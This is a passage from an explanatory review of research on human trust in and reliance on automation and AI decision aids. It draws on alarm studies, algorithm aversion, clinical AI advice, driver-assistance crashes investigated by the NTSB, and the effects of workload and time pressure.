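Choudhury and colleagues compare these results with two other series of experiments. Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew as people repeatedly received advice from an accurate AI model. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust sometimes fell while the automation was improving, and was hard to rebuild after people had used a system that performed poorly.

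### Does trust predict use?

Patton's review found that trust in automation only weakly predicts its use. The average correlation across many studies was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in use. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation, but the review lists the correlations from their experiments as −0.16 and 0.71, each from only six people, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size in such small samples. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, they found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

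Some studies, including *Transparent systems, opaque results*, have found much stronger links between trust and reliance. Links can also look stronger when people rate their own reliance. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants' median reliance rating rose roughly linearly with their trust rating. People who give high ratings on one question may tend to give high ratings on the next, however much they actually relied on the aid.

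Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared trust ratings with logged behaviour at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen military aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped below a threshold. Questionnaires measured trait trust (a person's general tendency to trust automation) before the trials and state trust (their trust in this system at that moment) after each one.

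Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Neither kind of trust predicted how long they used the automation, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. Without a prompt, aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The automation's reliability (70 or 90 per cent) did not significantly affect how much they used it, although five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference.

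With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. In a sample that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, which is three times Patton's average. Its finding that trust did not predict use is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the reviews.

Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones (112 of 680). One of the two groups had a time limit, and the researchers counted 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Without those cases, participants accepted 52 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13 per cent of the correct ones.

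Participants took some account of the quality of the advice, accepting 84 per cent of the correct recommendations and about half of the wrong ones. They made the right choice in 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 52 per cent they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation. Their trust in wrong advice was not especially low, which is consistent with how often they accepted it. For a typical nurse judging an easier case, the study's statistical model estimates trust at about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong advice. The experiment cannot show how often someone recognised an error and accepted it anyway, because nobody gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

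### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

The results differ partly because Lee's model explained most of the variation in use by following operators from run to run, whereas Patton's average correlation compares different people. For Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, Patton lists correlations between −0.17 and −0.23 across 18 operators. Both results can be true, because each operator may switch to manual control when their own trust falls, while one person's trust rating of 6 may mean the same as another's 8. Ranking people by their ratings is therefore a poor way to predict who will use the automation most.

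Most trust questionnaires also leave out self-confidence. In the illustrative formula, an operator who rates their trust at 7 would use the automation 88 per cent of the time if their self-confidence was 5, but 12 per cent if it was 9. Extra trust makes little difference once trust is well above self-confidence. If self-confidence is 5, raising trust from 8 to 10 increases use only from 95 to 99 per cent. This may help explain why greater reliability raised trust faster than use in Patton and Wickens's review.

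A questionnaire may measure trust in a whole system when people are choosing whether to use one part of it. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. The Army aviators gave one set of trust ratings after each trial, but they handed resource management to the automation more than twice as often as communications. Even perfectly reported trust in the whole system could not have predicted that difference. Asking about trust in each case separately helps only partly. Choudhury and colleagues did so, and suggest that people may accept advice because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. A nurse who doubts a diagnosis but has no better one in mind might therefore accept it.

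Trust may affect how closely people watch automation more than whether they use it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, after excluding a study in which people had to click for extra information. That average is very uncertain because it comes from only three correlations, in groups of 35 and six people. The link is still plausible, because an operator who does badly by hand may leave a distrusted controller on and check it constantly. Records of use alone would look the same for this operator as for one who trusts the controller completely.

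Even a questionnaire that predicted use perfectly would not show whether people were right to rely on the automation. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice. If the person and the system tend to make the same mistakes, this trust will grow even when both are wrong.

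## How false alarms, misses and first failures change use

A warning aid can warn of a problem that does not exist (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Two aids that are right equally often can affect their users very differently if one mostly gives false alarms and the other mostly misses problems. The timing of the errors also matters. People may also forgive a machine less readily than a person for the same mistake.

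### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

Suppose a machine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 inspections, and an alarm sounds in 95 per cent of inspections with a fault and 5 per cent of those without one. In 100,000 inspections there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 95 of them. It will also sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 inspections without a fault. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, will be true.

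This happens because faults are so rare that 5 per cent of the normal cases far outnumber 95 per cent of the faults. Catching every fault would raise the share of true alarms only to 2.0 per cent. If one inspection in 10 had a fault, the same alarm would be right 68 per cent of the times it sounded. An alarm can therefore do well in a test that includes many faults and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds in daily use.

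Ignoring such an alarm can be reasonable. On average, responding is worthwhile only if the harm from a fault would be more than about 54 times the burden of responding. An operator who has to cross the plant each time might reasonably stay put if the worst outcome is a small leak, but not if it is an explosion. But people may also stop responding when they should not. Wickens and Colcombe describe a "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore an aid's advice.

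Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the same sensor over 100,000 inspections, assuming its evidence follows the bell-shaped curves usual in signal detection theory.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
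|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9 per cent |
| High | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37 per cent |

According to Wickens and Colcombe, designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. A low threshold works only if people keep responding to the alarms. If operators act on a random half of them, they find about 48 faults, fewer than the 58 they would find by acting on every alarm at the high threshold. If they disable the low-threshold alarm, they lose all 95 of its detections.

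### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Compliance, or acting when an alarm sounds, should depend on what share of alarms are true. Reliance on silence, or holding back when no alarm sounds, should depend on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. With the low threshold, 98 per cent of alarms are false, but only about one silence in 19,000 occurs when there is a fault. An ideal user would therefore doubt this alarm when it sounded but not worry about the machine when it was silent.

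Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. He proposed that misses reduce reliance on the alarm's silence, so people watch the raw information themselves and have less attention for other work. In the strictest version of this model, each kind of error affects only one of the two responses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the strict version on 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. Each completed 80 half-minute trials, 40 of which included such a failure. One group had no aid, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One alert caught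 all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | Response time when an alert was true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alert) |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
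| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as the model predicts. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as people with the perfect one. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts and left people worse at detecting failures than those with no aid. They also led to some commission errors, since participants agreed with 35 per cent of them despite knowing that the aid gave false alarms.

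The tracking results did not fit the strict model. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so under the model its users should have followed the target as well as people with the perfect aid until an alert came. Their average tracking error before an alert was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The error was 182 with the miss-prone aid, but with only seven or eight people in each group, the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

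Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may be distracting in themselves. They also point out that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if at all, so false alarms could lead them to see the whole aid as unreliable. A third possibility is that people looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. This would be sensible even for someone who fully trusted the aid's silence, because the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, and nearly half of its alerts were false. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants with this aid took the longest to respond, but those participants might have taken even longer without looking first.

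Other research also suggests that false alarms have the broader effect. Wiczorek and Meyer found that under high risk, people whose system was prone to false alarms often looked for more information after both alarms and silence, while people with a miss-prone system did so often only after silence. Schuler's experiments gave more support to the strict model, because participants who learned after each case whether the aid had been right adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently. The two responses are therefore at least partly separate, but a designer who accepts more false alarms cannot assume that people will rely on silence as much as before.

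### False missile warnings in a fighter simulator

Even an alarm that is usually false may be worth having when a missed warning could be fatal. Deborah Cafarelli and R. John Hansman, in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (1998), tested US Air Force F-16 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation and was set to one of three false alarm rates.

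As false alarms increased, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred a lower level of automation and reacted more slowly to alerts, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Each further increase in false alarms seemed to slow their reactions less. But even pilots who expressed little trust in the sensor preferred to keep some automation on. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task. Keeping it on may have been a reasonable choice that a trust questionnaire would not have predicted.

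Choosing a lower level of automation may have been less reasonable, because the higher level improved pilots' survival in the scenarios tested. But survival was only one consideration, since a pilot on a non-combat mission gains little from a missile warning and still has to deal with the false alarms.

### Do early errors matter more than late ones?

Two aids with the same reliability can make their errors at different times. Suppose two aids are each wrong in 6 of 20 cases, so both are right 70 per cent of the time, but one makes all its errors in the first 10 cases and the other in the last 10. Someone who judged them only on the last 10 cases would find the first always right and the second right only 40 per cent of the time.

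*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) found that the more recent a warning system's errors were, the less participants trusted it and the less reliable they thought it was. Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle and relied on the system to avoid collisions while they did a tracking task by hand. The system's errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout.

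Giving more weight to an aid's recent errors is a mistake if its reliability is constant, because older errors are then just as informative. It is sensible if the reliability may have changed, as when a sensor gets dirty or a map goes out of date. Users often cannot tell which is the case, so the extra weight may be a reasonable precaution.

A first-failure effect, by contrast, would mean that the first error a person sees has special importance. A strong reaction to it can be reasonable too. If an aid is wrong in every fifth case, its accuracy so far falls from 100 to 80 per cent at the first error, but only from 83 to 80 per cent at the fifth. People who believed the aid was perfect also learn more from the first error than people who already knew it made mistakes. To show that a first-failure effect is irrational, researchers would have to find a stronger reaction than these two reasons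 justify.

The evidence for a distinct first-failure effect is limited. In a memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, people also lost trust after later errors. Participants in Dixon's experiment knew about the aid's errors in advance, which removed most of the surprise, but false alarms still harmed their performance.

A drop in trust after any one error, including the first, may also fade quickly. In an exploratory analysis of the nurses and physicians in their study, Choudhury and colleagues found that each one-point difference in trust in one recommendation went with a difference of about 0.27 points in trust in the next. If that link is causal, a one-point drop would shrink to about 0.07 points by the recommendation after that.

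### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Many people would forgive themselves for choosing a slow route to work but lose confidence in a navigation device that made the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses this example to introduce five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. "Algorithm aversion" means choosing the human even though the algorithm forecasts better.

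In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and estimated how well past business students had done, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made estimates from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's estimates alongside the true results. Another group made 15 estimates themselves and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next 10 students, at a dollar for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth.

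The model outperformed people in all five studies, but participants who had seen its estimates had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In the fourth study the alternative was another participant's estimates, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

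People who had seen both sets of estimates had evidence that the model was better, so rejecting it was a mistake. Those who had seen only the model's errors are harder to fault, because they had no record of their own errors for comparison and might reasonably have expected to do better.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a preference for algorithms. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the weight was 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The first group moved their guesses 45 per cent of the way towards the advice on average, and the second group moved theirs 30 per cent. At those averages, a first guess of 143 pounds would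 become 152 in the first group and 149 in the second.

Both groups still gave the advice too little weight. Someone who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move their estimate about halfway toward it, and this advice was the average of 415 people's estimates, so it deserved more weight. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, but the preference weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

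The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no estimates beforehand, chose the algorithm more often than the human. People may therefore start out favouring algorithms and turn against them after seeing them err. This does not always happen, however. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still favoured an expert system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

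Reviews have since tried to explain the differences between studies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be less favourable than a random response to the alternative about 56 per cent of the time. The size of the aversion varied with context, and they argue that it often results from how researchers study it.

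*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) reviews more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to a summary in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. It attributes the variation to two beliefs. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task did not require attention to the individual. For example, they preferred it for predicting product sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI has done at least as well as people at both. Learning about an algorithm can change some of these preferences. In *In Praise of Computation* (2025), about half of people chose a human and half an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

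Preferring human advice is under-reliance only if the algorithm would have given a better result. Most of these studies measured which source people preferred, so averaging their results cannot show how often people reject good advice. To measure that, researchers have to compare each decision with the correct answer.

### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, with 223 dermatologists who had about 15 years of experience on average. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI system's assessment and could then revise their answer. The researchers had told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate and arranged for it to be right in 19 of the 24 cases.

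The dermatologists were right in about 64 per cent of cases before seeing the AI's advice and 65 per cent afterwards. Copying the AI every time would have made them right in 79 per cent. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| First answer and advice | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 139 | 1,245 |
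| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 82 | 487 |

They switched in only 11 per cent of these disagreements, although the AI was right in 71 per cent of them. When the AI was right, they switched in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. They also did not choose the best cases for switching, as the AI was right in 63 per cent of the disagreements where they switched and 72 per cent of those where they did not.

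The scoring may exaggerate the problem, but it explains little of the result, because participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice on average. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion in response to the advice was therefore counted as keeping a wrong first answer. Participants also judged only images, with no patient to examine and no consequences for a mistake, so they may respond to advice differently in a clinic.

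Dermatologists in surveys seem to want more accuracy from AI than the rule for choosing between two answers requires. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a survey in Australia, 30.3 per cent of participants said they would accept an AI as an aid only if its error rate matched that of the best dermatologist. An aid can be useful well below that standard, especially when the user is unsure.

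*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) cites a survey of dermatologists in which 76 per cent said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if an AI system called a lesion malignant when they thought it benign. If the system called a lesion benign when they suspected cancer, 73 per cent said this would not make them less likely to take a biopsy. In the terms used for alarms, most would comply with a warning but not rely on its absence. This can be reasonable, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

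### The USS Vincennes

Rejecting a correct output can be disastrous. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own incorrect judgement.

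The outcome alone does not show that the crew chose unreasonably, because that depends on what other information they had in the few minutes before they fired and on the danger to the ship if the aircraft had been hostile. It is also unclear whether earlier errors had turned the crew against the system, as they turned Dietvorst's participants against the model. Kahn and colleagues point instead to the extreme stress the crew was under when they made the decision.

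## Workload, task complexity and fatigue

Researchers cannot easily reproduce the stress the Vincennes crew was under, but they can control how many tasks a person has at once, how hard those tasks are, how long they last and how much time the person gets. Workload is the share of a person's attention and effort that these demands take up. A heavy workload gives people good reason to let automation do some of the work, but leaves them less time to check whether the automation is right.

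### How attention leaves the automated task

Suppose an operator has to steer a marker onto a moving target, keep several fuel tanks level, and watch engine gauges that an automatic system normally corrects. If the operator stops steering, the marker drifts off the target within seconds and the mistake is obvious. If they stop watching the gauges, usually nothing happens, because the automation corrects the problem. Checking the gauges interrupts the steering and rarely reveals anything to fix, so the operator checks less often. They then see fewer of the automation's failures, which would have been their main reason to check more often.

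Operators miss more failures when they check a gauge less often. If a failed gauge shows a wrong reading for 10 seconds, an operator who looks every 12 seconds will catch about 83 per cent of failures, and one who looks every 30 seconds will catch 33 per cent. An operator may start looking less often without having decided to trust the automation more.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they describe as the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for engine malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others,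 it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor the engine, they caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see. The manual tasks alone cannot explain the poor detection either, because both groups had the same ones. Detection was poor when people had other work and the automation's reliability stayed constant. Changes in reliability may have kept the other group checking by reminding them that the automation could get worse. Whether the constant-reliability group should have checked more often depends on how much each check would have interfered with steering and fuel management.

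Most automation in service rarely fails. For *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other tasks. Among those who had the simple task or combined the complex one with other tasks, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than if it came in the last 10. People who had only the complex monitoring task noticed it equally well in both periods.

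Two processes probably contributed to the decline in monitoring. Attention to a monotonous task fades with time (the vigilance decrement), which would explain the decline among people who had only a simple task. For people with several tasks, the manual ones could also draw attention away. A complex monitoring task may hold attention better when it is the only one. If so, relieving operators of all other work will make them good monitors only if the monitoring takes some thought.

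People can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows, so putting the gauges in front of them does not ensure that they notice failures. In the 1990s, Duley and colleagues superimposed the monitoring display on the steering task, so that participants looking at one were also looking at the other, and they still missed failures.

If manual tasks draw attention away from an automated one, returning that task to manual control for a while should bring attention back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that it did. They timed the switch using either a model or the person's performance, and both methods improved monitoring. Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen (2001), in *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, add that the benefit lasts after the automation resumes, provided the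 person is ready to take over the task when the switch happens.

### Air traffic controllers and an automated motorway

Inaccurate aids can impair professionals' performance too. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulated future system where pilots share some of the controllers' decisions. An aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working without the aid. Eye tracking linked the missed conflict to fewer looks at the raw radar picture.

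The aid had therefore reduced workload but also made its own failures harder to catch. These two effects are difficult for a designer to separate, because controllers save effort partly by no longer examining every pair of aircraft themselves.

Some people may notice a failure and still not act. In a driving simulator, 20 people rode in a self-driving car on an automated motorway, either leading a line of cars or following one at a gap of 1 second or a quarter of a second. Their bodily signals and their own ratings both indicated less activation and less mental effort than in ordinary driving. When the system then failed, only half of the drivers took over the speed control, which they had to do to avoid closing to within 0.1 metres of the car in front.

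With 20 people, the true share who would take over could be from about 27 to 73 per cent. The drivers rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment, so some of those who did nothing may have seen the gap closing and expected the system to recover. If so, a clearer signal that it had failed would have helped them more than an instruction to watch the road.

### Drivers using partial automation

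Many new cars have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and taking over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, gave three groups of drivers four weeks with Pilot Assist, Volvo's version. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that the drivers paid less attention to the road when using the automation than when driving manually. In two groups, distraction while using the automation increased between the first and second parts of the trial. Drivers in the third group often used their hands and eyes for other things from the start.

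The institute describes a second study in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month while researchers recorded how often they triggered its reminders to pay attention. At the time, the car measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Drivers soon learned to work around such limits.

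Drivers choose when to turn automation on, and they probably do so more on easy roads, where they might have looked away more anyway. This makes it hard to say how much distraction the automation causes. The increase over time in two of the Volvo groups is better evidence that drivers adapt to the automation.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) covers two night-time crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, and ran into stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or swerved.

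In the first crash, in San Antonio, the road was straight and well lit, and the stopped car would have been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A camera that tracked his eyes recorded this sequence in the last 5 seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
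| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total. The car had also alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away for at least 5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

His last three looks at the screen each lasted no more than 2 seconds, the maximum that American guidelines recommend for a single glance. But a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, suggests that glances within this limit can still be risky. Drivers steering by hand looked away from the road and then met a hazard about 2.5 seconds ahead. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often.

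Drivers also find rare hazards harder to see. In one laboratory experiment, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect sudden hazards in scenes shown for less than half a second. In another, only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57 per cent of the obvious hazards. A driver on an almost empty motorway at ten at night has little reason to expect a parked car in the middle lane, and even less reason to expect to have to deal with it if the car has handled every earlier situation.

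The car's monitoring system classed the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds. It counted a driver as distracted only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road for 4 per cent of the time. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, already requires cars to detect repeated short glances away to earn its top rating. The NTSB recommended that Ford add this detection.

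In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the NTSB found a different weakness. The monitoring system could not distinguish a phone held in the driver's line of sight from the road behind it. Its data indicated that she was facing the windscreen for the whole of the last 5 seconds, but a photograph taken 2 seconds before the impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone. At the speed limit she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for up to 7.9 seconds, instead of about 5.

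The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention to over-reliance on the automation. The eye-tracking record is good evidence that the San Antonio driver was distracted and so failed to supervise BlueCruise constantly, as it requires. It is weaker evidence that the automation caused the distraction, because nobody knows how often he would have looked at the screen if he had been steering. Drinking and speeding make the Philadelphia case even harder to interpret. The field trials, which compare attention with and without automation, support the NTSB's explanation in general but cannot show whether it is true of a particular driver.

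Two crashes are also too few to show how common such failures are, and the official statistics are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. The NTSB concluded that the national database of crashes involving these systems probably misses many of them.

### Hard tasks and hard checks

Task complexity differs from workload, since a person can be busy with several easy tasks or have a single very hard one. Complexity depends on both how hard the task is to do unaided and how hard the aid's answer is to check, which is called verification complexity. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. A reader who does not know Finnish can neither translate a Finnish letter nor check a translation of it. Estimating the size of a crowd takes a few seconds, but checking the estimate means counting the crowd.

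Whether a person should check an aid's answer depends partly on how long checking takes, even when the job is equally hard and the aid equally reliable. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes by hand, an aid gets it right 95 per cent of the time, and an undetected error wastes 100 minutes. Accepting every answer without checking wastes 5 minutes on average. If a check takes 2 minutes and always finds an error, checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones by hand takes 3.5 minutes on average, so the person should check. If the only way to check is to do the whole job again, checking takes 30 minutes, so the person should accept the answer.

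Most research links automation bias to multitasking. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites work by Lyell and colleagues showing that it also occurs when people have only one task. Competing tasks cannot explain the bias in that case, but the difficulty of checking the advice may. The study also cites a meta-analysis of clinical decision software, in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If clinicians without the software were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25 per cent. The figure combines tasks as different as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the difficulty of checking.

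Task difficulty has less predictable effects. It can lower people's self-confidence, which makes them more likely to hand the task over to automation. But in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, only people whose sole task was complex monitoring showed no decline in detection. An interface that makes the raw information easier to read will therefore help people check the automation, but one that leaves them nothing to work out may make them stop paying attention.

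### Why busy people do not always use automation

The evidence is mixed on whether people use automation to relieve a heavy workload. If they did, those who reported the most workload would use it the most. The Army aviators followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher, but they still kept some tasks for themselves.

One reason people under-use aids is that automation changes the work without always reducing it. Brookhuis and colleagues cite several studies in which people who watched systems for malfunctions over long periods reported a high workload, even though the task gave them little information to process. Someone using an unreliable aid has to do this monitoring on top of their other work. They may also have to find out what has gone wrong, which can take many seconds in a car that needs a response within one second. Someone who expects this may reasonably decide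 that doing the job by hand is less work.

Switching automation on also takes effort, often when the operator is busiest. If setting up an automatic controller takes 20 seconds and then saves 4 seconds of work a minute, the operator makes up that time after 5 minutes. An operator with a quiet period ahead can easily spare the 20 seconds, but one in the middle of an emergency may not have them, even though the saving would be most useful then. A higher workload can therefore reduce the use of automation.

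Workload ratings can also hide a real link between workload and automation use. Suppose two operators rate their workload out of 10 after a session. The first had an easy session, left the automation off, and rated the workload 5. The second had a hard session that would have rated 8 by hand, but turned on the automation, which removed 4 points of effort and added 1 for monitoring. Both report a workload of 5, even though the demands of the session completely determined who used the automation. To find the link, researchers have to measure the demands before people respond to them, or control the demands directly.

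### Time pressure

Time pressure might make people follow an aid more, because they cannot work out the answer themselves, or less, because they have no time to consider the advice. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images of tissue. Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Pathologists estimate it by eye because counting the cells, though more accurate, takes too long for routine use.

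The participants first judged all 20 images alone. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again with estimates from an AI system. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
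| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| How far final estimates moved from the first estimate to the AI's | 48 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI improved accuracy overall. When a countdown put people under time pressure, they moved further towards its estimate, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If a pathologist first estimated 20 per cent and the AI estimated 40, the average final answer would be 29.6 without the countdown and 30.8 with it.

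Rosbach and colleagues treat the larger movement as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information because it is there. But people who are less accurate when hurried should give more weight to advice. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

w = e² / (e² + a²)

where e is the person's typical error and a is the AI's. Taking the unaided errors in the table for e, and assuming that a is 14 points, the best weight is 48 per cent without the countdown and 54 per cent with it. The exact match is a coincidence of the assumed figure, but the increase hardly depends on it. If a is 10 the best weight rises from 65 to 70 per cent, and if a is 20 it rises from 32 to 37. People responded to time pressure about as much as they should have, though they may still have followed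 the AI on the wrong images.

The evidence for automation bias is in the rows about right answers that became wrong. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one genetic test. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7 per cent), someone who was on the correct side when working alone ended up on the wrong side with the AI, which was also wrong. In 29 other cases, the AI's correct advice moved someone from the wrong side to the right one.

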